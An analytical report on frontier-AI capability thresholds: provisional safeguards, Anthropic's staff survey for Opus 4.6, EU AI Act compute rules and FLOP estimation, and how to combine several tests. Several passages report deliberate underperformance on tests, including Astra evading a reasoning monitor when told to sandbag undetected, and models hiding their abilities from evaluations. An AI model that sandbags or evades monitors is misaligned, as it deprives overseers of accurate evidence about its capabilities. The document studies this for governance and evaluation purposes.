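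Irregular, a security laboratory, provided the outside results for cybersecurity. According to the system card, which OpenAI published with the model on 3 September, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Someone with only these results could reasonably have stayed at "cannot rule out". OpenAI's own experts had demonstrated success against two well-protected targets, but the threshold requires "many", so the company had to make a judgement and chose the cautious one.

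SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra's biological capabilities and safeguards, and four private companies looked for ways around its restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so part of the outside evidence was missing when the model came out.

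OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders. On one set of tasks, which involve building a demonstration to confirm that a security flaw is real, the ordinary version completed 2.4 percent, compared with 92 percent for the version for vetted defenders.

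Ordinary users therefore bear some of the burden of the precaution. Axios reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. But the first organisations got the model within four weeks of the first alarm, which a simple ban would not have allowed.

OpenAI settled the cybersecurity question much faster than the biology question because success is easier to demonstrate in cybersecurity. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack worked, and experts can run the attack safely in an isolated laboratory. The best available tests in biology are laboratory studies with harmless substitutes, and these take months. A developer can therefore expect a provisional trigger to last a short time if it can safely test the dangerous act itself, but should plan for a long one if it can test only a substitute.

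### Ruling out a crossing by survey

Anthropic took a different approach to its AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests. On one test of making code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up, above the 300-fold cutoff and more than double its result with the standard set-up.

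Anthropic based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The company reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their first answers were less clear, according to a system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Eleven thought such a replacement unlikely, three thought it likely with improvements, and two thought it already possible.

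Anthropic contacted those five people to clarify their views. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of them never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that, after follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not say. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

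It was reasonable for Anthropic to check inconsistent answers, but it should have checked answers on both sides. If it contacts only the people who think the model has crossed the threshold, the follow-up can only reduce their number. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it warned that staff might feel freer to imply high risk in a survey than in a direct conversation.

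The survey's wording was a bigger problem. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 percent. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. With a loss ratio of 100, a developer needs a probability below about 1 percent to treat the model as safe, but "Unlikely" covered both 1 percent and 49 percent. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write in any number.

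Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The most important table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do. In its own studies, developers had also been poor judges of how much AI helped them. Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gains at anywhere from 30 to 700 percent.

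Some critics thought Anthropic should not have reached a negative determination. Mowshowitz argued that the company had to rule out a crossing, not just find one improbable. He also quoted Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said the decision went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy and thought the original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt.

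Anthropic had a better case than the survey alone suggests. Staff described specific weaknesses in Opus 4.6, including difficulty managing ambiguous week-long tasks and revising plans when new information arrived. The company admitted that the model was in a "gray zone", and it did some of what a provisional trigger would have required. At the AI R&D-4 threshold, its policy required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and an argument that the risk from a model pursuing its own aims was acceptable. Anthropic prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so that compliance would depend less on a subjective judgement of the model's capabilities.

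Given those steps, it is hard to see what Anthropic gained by insisting that the model was below the threshold. It could have said that it could not rule out a crossing and applied the same measures, without relying so heavily on 16 opinions.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) also said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use. Much of this evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. The decision was probably right, but a developer cannot use experience after release to justify releasing a more dangerous model.

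METR also objected to the threshold because AI could greatly accelerate research without completely replacing a researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. By August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

Deliberate underperformance may make rule-outs even harder. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so these results are not evidence that it underperforms on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect covert underperformance reliably.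 If a low score might be deliberate, fewer models can pass a strict rule-out, and developers will need provisional triggers more often.

### Do provisional safeguards ever end?

This is the most practical objection to provisional triggers. Neither of the 2025 biology decisions led to a clear answer, and both companies have carried the safeguards over to later models. OpenAI did settle Astra's status, but it did so by confirming that the model had crossed the threshold. None of these three cases ended with a developer showing that the model had been below the threshold and lifting the safeguards.

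It can be sensible to keep the safeguards without ever settling whether the old model crossed the threshold. By the time a long laboratory study is finished, a more capable model has usually replaced the one it tested, so even a study that clears the old model provides little evidence about the new one. The safeguards may also become less burdensome as filters become more precise.

But stricter safeguards can also block more legitimate work. In SecureBio's tests, the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 1 percent to 4.7 percent. These blocks hinder biologists doing legitimate work, and if nobody is trying to find out whether the threshold was crossed, they may continue for years without the biologists knowing whether they were necessary.

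A review date is better than an expiry date, which would be dangerous because a developer could end the safeguards just by failing to finish the tests. When a developer applies a provisional trigger, it could publish which result would settle the question, who will produce that result, and when the developer will next report on progress. If the date passed without an answer, the safeguards would stay in place and the developer would explain the delay. OpenAI's August statement on Astra described the precautions in detail but gave no review date.

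### What the label tells outsiders

People also object that a provisional label gives very little information, because a model "treated as High" could be far past the threshold or merely hard to test. OpenAI gave this biology label to both Astra and GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest model of that generation. The scores OpenAI reported for Luna exceeded only two of the four cutoffs.

The statistics support this objection for models near the threshold. In the earlier 100-task example, the confidence-bound rule applied the safeguards to more than 99 percent of models with a true score of 55 percent, but also to 76 percent of those with a true score of 45 percent. The label is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely for a model above the threshold as for one below it. The absence of the label is much more informative, because a model with a true score of 45 percent is roughly 70 times as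 likely to go without safeguards as one with a true score of 55 percent. A cautious rule is designed to make clearance meaningful, which makes the label less useful as a warning.

Developers can give people better information without changing the rule by stating separately which safeguards apply and what they believe about the model. OpenAI did this for Astra's cyber capabilities, moving from "cannot rule out" to a positive determination as the evidence improved. It also applied the higher label selectively. Later in September, it determined that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were below the Critical level, after Sol succeeded in 5.5 percent of attempts on the test of recent flaws and Luna in none. In biology, "treated as High" still covers both models shown to have reached that level and models for which it cannot be ruled out.

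A related complaint is that responding to a provisional trigger may take too little effort to show that a developer takes the risk seriously. A company can announce that its model might be dangerously capable, filter a small range of topics, and get credit for caution as well as publicity for the model. Outsiders who see only the announcement cannot easily tell real precaution from marketing. The biology safeguards of 2025 affected few ordinary users and did not stop either company from releasing its model.

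OpenAI's treatment of Astra was more costly. The company paused training, kept its largest run on hold, moved work to new systems and spent substantial computing power on monitoring. It described "great cost and delays" to its research but published no total, and some of these costs followed from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. That could mean that the safeguards were ready quickly, or that the company was reluctant to wait. OpenAI both determined Astra's capability level and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient, a conflict of interest that a later section discusses.

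However, if two safeguards stop the same attacks, the cheaper one is better, and a developer is more likely to apply it while the evidence is still weak. Critics should ask for proof that the safeguards work, such as published results from outside attackers and prompt disclosure of failures. Anthropic's classifier gap is a good reason to insist on this, because the company had announced safeguards and was paying for them but did not notice for eleven months that part of the protection was missing.

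## Compute thresholds and estimates of training compute

A compute threshold can trigger duties, such as notifying a regulator or preparing tests, before a model exists, whereas a provisional trigger still needs a model to test. Developers reserve chips, electricity and money months before a large training run and can work out roughly how much compute it will take. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the European threshold costs tens of millions of euros, an amount few companies would spend without budgeting for it first.

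### The European procedure

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classes models with such capabilities as systemic-risk models. Their providers, normally the companies that develop them and put them on the European market, must evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

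The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the procedure. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

1. Before the main training run starts, the provider estimates the total compute the model will use.
2. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The two weeks run from when the model meets the threshold or when the provider knows that it will, whichever comes first.
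3. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider tracks actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life, and notifies the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold.
4. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

The duty to notify can arise before the systemic-risk obligations, because it depends on what the provider can reasonably foresee, while those obligations begin when the model meets the condition.

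The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing rules for high-risk AI systems but leaving unchanged Articles 51 and 52, which contain the threshold, the two-week limit and the right to contest the classification. The obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

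### What counts as training

As a general rule, providers count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what to include and what providers may leave out.

| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and attacks by testers |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
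| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a parent model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Exploratory research and failed data experiments |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best ones.

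Providers can estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips N, the time they ran L in seconds, their peak speed H in FLOP per second, and the average share of that speed they achieved, U:

C = N × L × H × U

The design method, for large models that use all their parameters on every token, is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it trains on. For each token, each parameter requires about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training corrects the model. D counts repeated text each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

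Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, so P must be the number used per token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

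### A 30 percent margin

A provider may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. A reported 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore consistent with anything from 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, and any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves it uncertain whether the model has crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The procedure compares the estimate itself with the threshold, without adding a safety margin. A cautious provider would contact the AI Office once its estimate reached 7.7 × 10^24, since an unnecessary letter is only a small burden.

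The two methods can disagree by far more than 30 percent. The Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed models to justify its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which it uses to judge whether a model is general-purpose. One of the models had a billion parameters and had used 370,000 hours of chip time. Assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed, the Commission estimated that it used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The design formula implies that a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model on the list.

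The description matches Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. For that model, the design formula gives about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the lower threshold. Some of the difference may be compute that the formula leaves out, because Meta also ran larger models to help train this one. But the assumed 50 percent chip utilization is probably much too high. A provider can look up its actual utilization, so its own estimate should be far better than one made from a public description.

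### A model that crosses after its main run

Suppose a developer plans a model with 120 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens:

6 × (120 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) = 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 6 percent below the threshold. After the main run, the developer adds 10 percent more training, which brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25.

| Date | What the developer knows | Total compute | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
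| 1 March | The plan covers only the main run | 9.4 × 10^24 expected | Track compute |
| 20 June | The main run has finished as planned | 9.4 × 10^24 used | Track compute |
| 1 July | Managers have approved the extra training | 1.03 × 10^25 expected | Notify the Commission by 15 July |
| 26 July | The extra training is about two-thirds done | 10^25 used | Meet the systemic-risk obligations |
| 4 August | The extra training has finished | 1.03 × 10^25 used | Continue to meet them |

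The duty to notify arose on 1 July, 25 days before the model crossed the threshold, assuming the developer had not planned the extra training from the start. If it had, the March estimate was incomplete, the crossing was already foreseeable, and the notification was due by 15 March. Almost every commercial model gets further training after its main run, so a regulator should ask to see what the first plan included.

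An ordinary estimation error could have the same effect as the extra training. If the developer's March figure had been 10 percent too low, which is a third of the error the Commission allows, the main run alone would have crossed the threshold.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, but it has to prove this, usually by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises the provider to describe the model's size, data and training methods too. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The developer in the example, only 3 percent above it, would have a good case if its model scored well below the leading ones. Promised safeguards do not help, because the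 Commission treats reducing a risk as one of the obligations rather than as grounds for exemption from them.

Contesting the classification does not suspend the obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider has been subject to the obligations since the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the obligations end on the day it informs the provider. If the developer sent its arguments on 15 July and the Commission accepted them on 30 September, the obligations would have applied from 26 July to 30 September. The law thus makes the threshold a provisional trigger, and a slow decision keeps the provider under the obligations for longer. The guidelines give the Commission no deadline. After an acceptance, the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

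The weakness of this procedure is that the European Commission judges high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models at the time of notification, not against a fixed level. If a new model with the abilities of Claude Opus 4 were notified at the end of 2026, it would be far behind the leaders, and its provider could plausibly claim that it lacked high-impact capabilities. Yet it would be just as useful to a terrorist as Opus 4 was in 2025. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, but the compute rule would no longer be enough to classify it as one.

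### When another company modifies the model

All later training by the original provider counts towards the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk obligations.

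The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. But for very large models the limit is very high. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the threshold for a new model, without reaching the limit. A company that didn't know the original model's training compute would reach its limit at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

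The rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25. If an independent company had added the last 10 percent in the worked example, its addition would have been well under a third of the original compute, and the original developer would have stayed under the threshold. Neither would have had to notify anyone, even though the model's total compute would have been the same. A series of companies could each add a little less than a third in the same way. Counting all the compute used to train a set of weights, whoever did the training, would close the gap, but each company would then need reliable records from the one before.

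According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the AI Office assumed in 2025 that no existing modification was large enough to make the company that made it the provider of a systemic-risk model. In the final guidelines, the Commission still expected few modifications to meet the criterion, but it expected the number to grow as companies use more compute to modify models.

### The American thresholds

The threshold of 10^26 operations in American state law goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The separate threshold for biology was sensible, because a specialised model can be dangerous even when it is too small for any general threshold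 to cover.

California's SB 53 applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The law covers a company once it starts training a model intending to use that much compute, so California also relies on the developer's plans. The statute has no equivalent of the Commission's list of exclusions or its 30 percent margin. For example, it does not specify whether a developer has to count the compute used to generate synthetic data.

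New York's RAISE Act uses the 10^26 threshold as well. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also required a training cost above $100 million, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. The developer in the worked example would have to notify the Commission in July, but its model would have used only about a tenth of the compute needed to fall under either state's law.

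### Estimates from outside

Regulators and researchers often have to estimate training compute without the developer's records. The estimate is easy when the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the design formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure.

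The developers of most leading models publish neither number, so Epoch AI works from reports about the chips and the length of training, or infers the compute from benchmark scores. The second method is of little use for a threshold because it estimates compute from capability, when compute is supposed to predict capability. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence. The true figure could be three times higher or lower for estimates with the best label, and 10 or 30 times higher or lower for those with weaker labels. An outside estimate of 5 × 10^25 with the best label is therefore good evidence that a model is above the European threshold, but an estimate of 2 × 10^25 is not, because the true value could be 7 × 10^24.

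In February 2025, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, corrected his post *A new generation of AIs*, which had presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of the first models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic had told him that it would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Under a threshold like California's, that correction changes whether the model is covered. Outsiders can use their estimates to choose which developers to question, but determining whether a model near the threshold exceeds it requires the developer's own logs.

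### Less compute for the same capability

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold covers less of what its drafters were worried about. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If compute needs kept halving at that rate, a developer could use about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026 to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP three years earlier. This estimate is rough, because the authors' range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time implies that the compute needed would fall by a factor of between 6 and 150 over three years.

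Lowering the threshold as methods improve would bring in many ordinary models, because a model's dangerous abilities depend on its data and training as well as its total compute. It would be better to keep the compute threshold for early notice and add quick capability tests for smaller models, as METR's template does.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, gets around the count more directly. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher then generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A student with 40 billion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens, including the new ones, using 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's official total of 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the European threshold because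 the Commission lets the developer leave out the compute that trained the teacher.

The teacher's compute is excluded because a student usually learns only part of what its teacher can do, and counting all of that compute would put tiny models in the same class as the largest. New York's original bill handled this better by covering a distilled model separately if its own training was expensive enough. A regulator could also require the developer to name the teacher and compare the two models' scores on dangerous tasks. The teacher's status in Europe is less clear if the developer never sells it. The Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product, and making training data for a commercial student arguably qualifies.

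The Commission also allows providers to leave the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data out of their totals. A developer could lower its total by publishing the data it generated, but this would also give the data to its competitors.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses after release, which OpenAI's Pro versions increase to get better results. No rule for counting training compute can correct for this later use, so evaluators have to account for it by testing models with at least as many attempts and as much reasoning as a determined user could afford. Training compute has also become a less reliable indicator of the capability of the model itself. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of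 training.

### How many models will cross

Better methods let some capable models stay below the threshold, but cheaper chips and larger budgets push many more above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90 percent ranges).

Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Reaching the low end of the forecast from there would take about 21 new models a year, and reaching the high end would take about 79. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. If only 20 of them did, the total is now above 50. These counts rely on outside estimates of training compute, so models near the threshold may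 be misclassified, and unannounced models are missing.

According to Bertuzzi, experts and European governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from earlier in the year had listed a review among the Commission's priorities. The growing number of models matters because the AI Office has to read every notification and judge every attempt to contest one. If most notifications are for models several years behind the leaders, the office will have less time for the few models that need close attention.

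### Selecting models or limiting them

Most researchers who favour compute thresholds want to use them only to select models for closer study. Like the Frontier Model Forum, Heim and Koessler (2024) treat compute as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and they would not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The errors described above are tolerable in a filter. After a false alarm, the developer only has to submit a notification and run some tests, so a regulator can set the threshold low and accept many false alarms.

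Others want to use compute to limit development itself. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a legal cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and a cap on how fast a model may run. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an international agreement with a training cap of 10^24 FLOP. Their case depends on two problems with capability tests: a model may deliberately fail them, and testing can do damage, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Governments could also check each other's compliance with a compute cap by counting chips and inspecting data centres, which is much easier than agreeing on what a test result means.

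These are serious arguments, and a filter doesn't work well for a model that nobody can test reliably. But a cap bans every model above it, including harmless and perhaps very useful ones, so the number has to be roughly right. The two proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000. The lower one would have ruled out Llama 3.1 405B, which used 38 times as much compute as that cap allows and has been available for anyone to download since 2024. A cap would also have to be lowered continually. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a developer training at an unchanged cap could, after two years, reach performance that would have taken eight times as much compute at the start.

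Compute thresholds work better as points where a developer must stop and justify further training than as flat caps. For example, a regulator could require an approved safety argument, of the kind in METR's template, before each fourfold increase in training compute, and refuse permission if the tests were too weak to support the argument. This would give developers a reason to improve the tests, which a flat cap does not. In an emergency, a government might still need a temporary cap because it can impose one faster than it can judge dozens of safety arguments.

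## Using several indicators and alternative definitions

People can define a threshold by training compute, a benchmark score, a description of a dangerous ability, the measured help that a model gives a novice, or the size of the company that built it. There are good reasons for each, but the same model can meet one threshold and not another.

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods that need only a third of the compute that developers needed in 2024 for the same performance. A developer or lawmaker might reasonably choose any of these seven definitions:

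| Definition | Threshold | Result | Past the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Effective compute | 10^26 FLOP with 2024 methods | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Benchmark score | 50% of laboratory-planning tasks | 58% | Yes |
| Described ability | Can guide a novice through making a biological weapon | Experts think not, because it makes serious practical mistakes | No |
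| Measured help | Doubles novices' success rate in a laboratory trial | Trial unfinished | Unknown |
| Developer's revenue | $500 million a year | $200 million | No |
| Developer's AI spending | $1 billion a year | $1.4 billion | Yes |

The answers differ mainly because the definitions measure different things. Developers spend money on compute, which they use to produce capabilities, some of which help people cause harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. Spending and compute can be measured sooner and checked more easily than capabilities or risk, but each measure can be a poor guide to the next. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that longer reasoning at the time of use has weakened the link between compute and capabilities. Revenue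 is hardly evidence of danger, and lawmakers use it mainly to spare small companies the cost of compliance.

### Any, all, or two of three

A developer that runs several tests for the same ability needs a rule for combining them. Suppose it has three tests, each of which misses a true crossing 20 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Under an "any" rule, one positive result is enough to require the safeguards. The rule misses a crossing only if all three tests do, which happens 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). But a false alarm from any one test triggers the rule, so the false-alarm rate rises to 27.1 percent (1 − 0.9³).

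An "all" rule requires three positive results. It misses 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 percent, of crossings and gives false alarms 0.1 percent of the time. A "two of three" rule misses 10.4 percent and gives false alarms 2.8 percent of the time. Both rates are lower than for a single test.

The best rule depends on the loss ratio L and the prior odds O. With these tests, a positive result multiplies the odds that the model has crossed by 8, and a negative one divides them by 4.5. One positive and two negatives therefore divide the odds by about 2.5, so treating the model as below the threshold has the lower expected loss only if L × O is at most 2.5. If L is 100, this requires prior odds of about 1 to 40 or lower. "Two of three" suits models that probably have not crossed, and "any" suits models near the threshold. "All" is the best of the three only if L × O is below 0.07. At even odds, that means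 a false alarm must be at least 14 times as bad as a missed crossing.

With even odds and a loss ratio of 100, three negative results are not quite enough to clear a model, because they cut the odds by a factor of 91 and the rule requires a factor of 100.

Counting how many tests indicate danger makes sense only when the tests measure the same ability. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if it is bad at hacking, so a rule that covers several dangers has to be triggered by any one of them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists a dozen threat scenarios, and a model reaches the High level if its deployment could substantially contribute to any one of them. Such a rule raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 12 independent assessments had a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a harmless model would set off at least one of them 46 percent of the time.

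### When one result is missing

Suppose the developer uses the "two of three" rule and the third test is unfinished at the deadline. If the first two tests give the same result, the third cannot change the decision. They give different results for 32 percent of models past the threshold and 18 percent of models below it, and in those cases the decision depends on how the rule treats the missing result.

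When a rule requires two positive results from three tests and one result is missing, the error rates depend on how the missing result is counted. If it counts as positive, one other positive is enough, so the rule misses 4 percent of crossings and gives false alarms 19 percent of the time. If it counts as negative, both other tests must be positive, so the rule misses 36 percent of crossings and gives false alarms 1 percent of the time. An evaluator can apply the same worst-case reasoning to missing tasks within one test, but here each missing result is a third of the evidence.

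Counting the missing result as positive is usually better. A split between the two finished tests raises the odds that the threshold has been crossed by a factor of about 1.8, so a developer that was worried before the tests should be slightly more worried after them. Counting missing results as negative would also reward a developer that expects a positive result on the third test for never finishing it.

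### When the tests fail together

These figures depend on the errors being independent, but errors in AI tests often have a common cause. Refusals, weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance can lower a model's score on every biology test at once.

Suppose that 10 percent of models past the threshold hide their ability from all three tests, that the tests' other misses are independent, and that each test's overall miss rate is still 20 percent. Suppose also that 5 percent of models below the threshold set off all three tests because they saw the answers in training, and that each test's overall false-alarm rate is still 10 percent.

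| Rule | Missed, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Missed, shared causes | False alarms, shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Any | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.1% | 19.2% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| All | 48.8% | 0.1% | 36.8% | 5.0% |

Each test is as accurate as before, but the "any" rule now misses more than twelve times as many crossings. Adding more tests with the same weakness would never bring the share of missed crossings below 10 percent. A developer gains more from tests that fail for different reasons. For example, a model cannot deliberately lower its own training compute, so a compute estimate can help a developer spot suspiciously low test scores, even though it is a poor measure of danger by itself.

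### Fallback indicators

A fallback indicator is a second measurement, named in advance, to be used if the main one is missing or no longer informative. American export controls on supercomputers show what can happen without one. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by a threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached it, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric became obsolete, and according to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

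Policymakers have since written fallbacks into AI rules. The 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 order was to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote a fuller technical definition. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to set new compute thresholds from January 2027. If the agency was late, the original definition would have stayed in force.

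A developer can write the same kind of clause for its tests. The clause might say that if the laboratory trial has not finished by the deadline, or if two successive models have scored above 90 percent on the troubleshooting test, the developer will base its decision on a campaign by outside experts. Before adopting the clause, the developer should run this fallback on earlier models to see whether the two methods would have led to the same decisions. The fallback needs a cautious cutoff because it is normally the weaker test and the developer should not gain by switching to it. It should not rely on the same graders or software as the main test, or both results may be missing at once.

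Anthropic fell back on its staff survey once its automated AI research tests had saturated. A developer that plans to do this should set the survey's wording, the cutoff and the rules for following up on answers before anyone responds.

Meta lets an earlier result replace a new one when a model has had only minor changes, such as light fine-tuning or a new tool. It presumes that the changed model has the same risk level as the original. This saves work, but it fails if a change that looks minor greatly increases the model's abilities, and Meta decides which changes are minor.

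A fallback could also work without any score. The United States prohibits companies from manufacturing a chemical that is not on a government list of known substances unless they have a licence. The Institute for Law & AI describes a similar definition for AI, which would cover models until regulators understand their capabilities. Someone would still have to decide when a model is well enough understood, but a missing test result would keep the model under regulation.

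### Fixing the list before the results arrive

A developer that can choose among several definitions after seeing the results can pick one that clears its model. Safeguards then apply only if every definition requires them, which is as bad as an "all" rule. A critic who always cites the most alarming test raises as many false alarms as an "any" rule.

Publishing the list in advance prevents both, if it also states which definition decides or how to combine the definitions. An unclear list can cause trouble, as in OpenAI's dispute over California's law, where the company had two frameworks with different categories.

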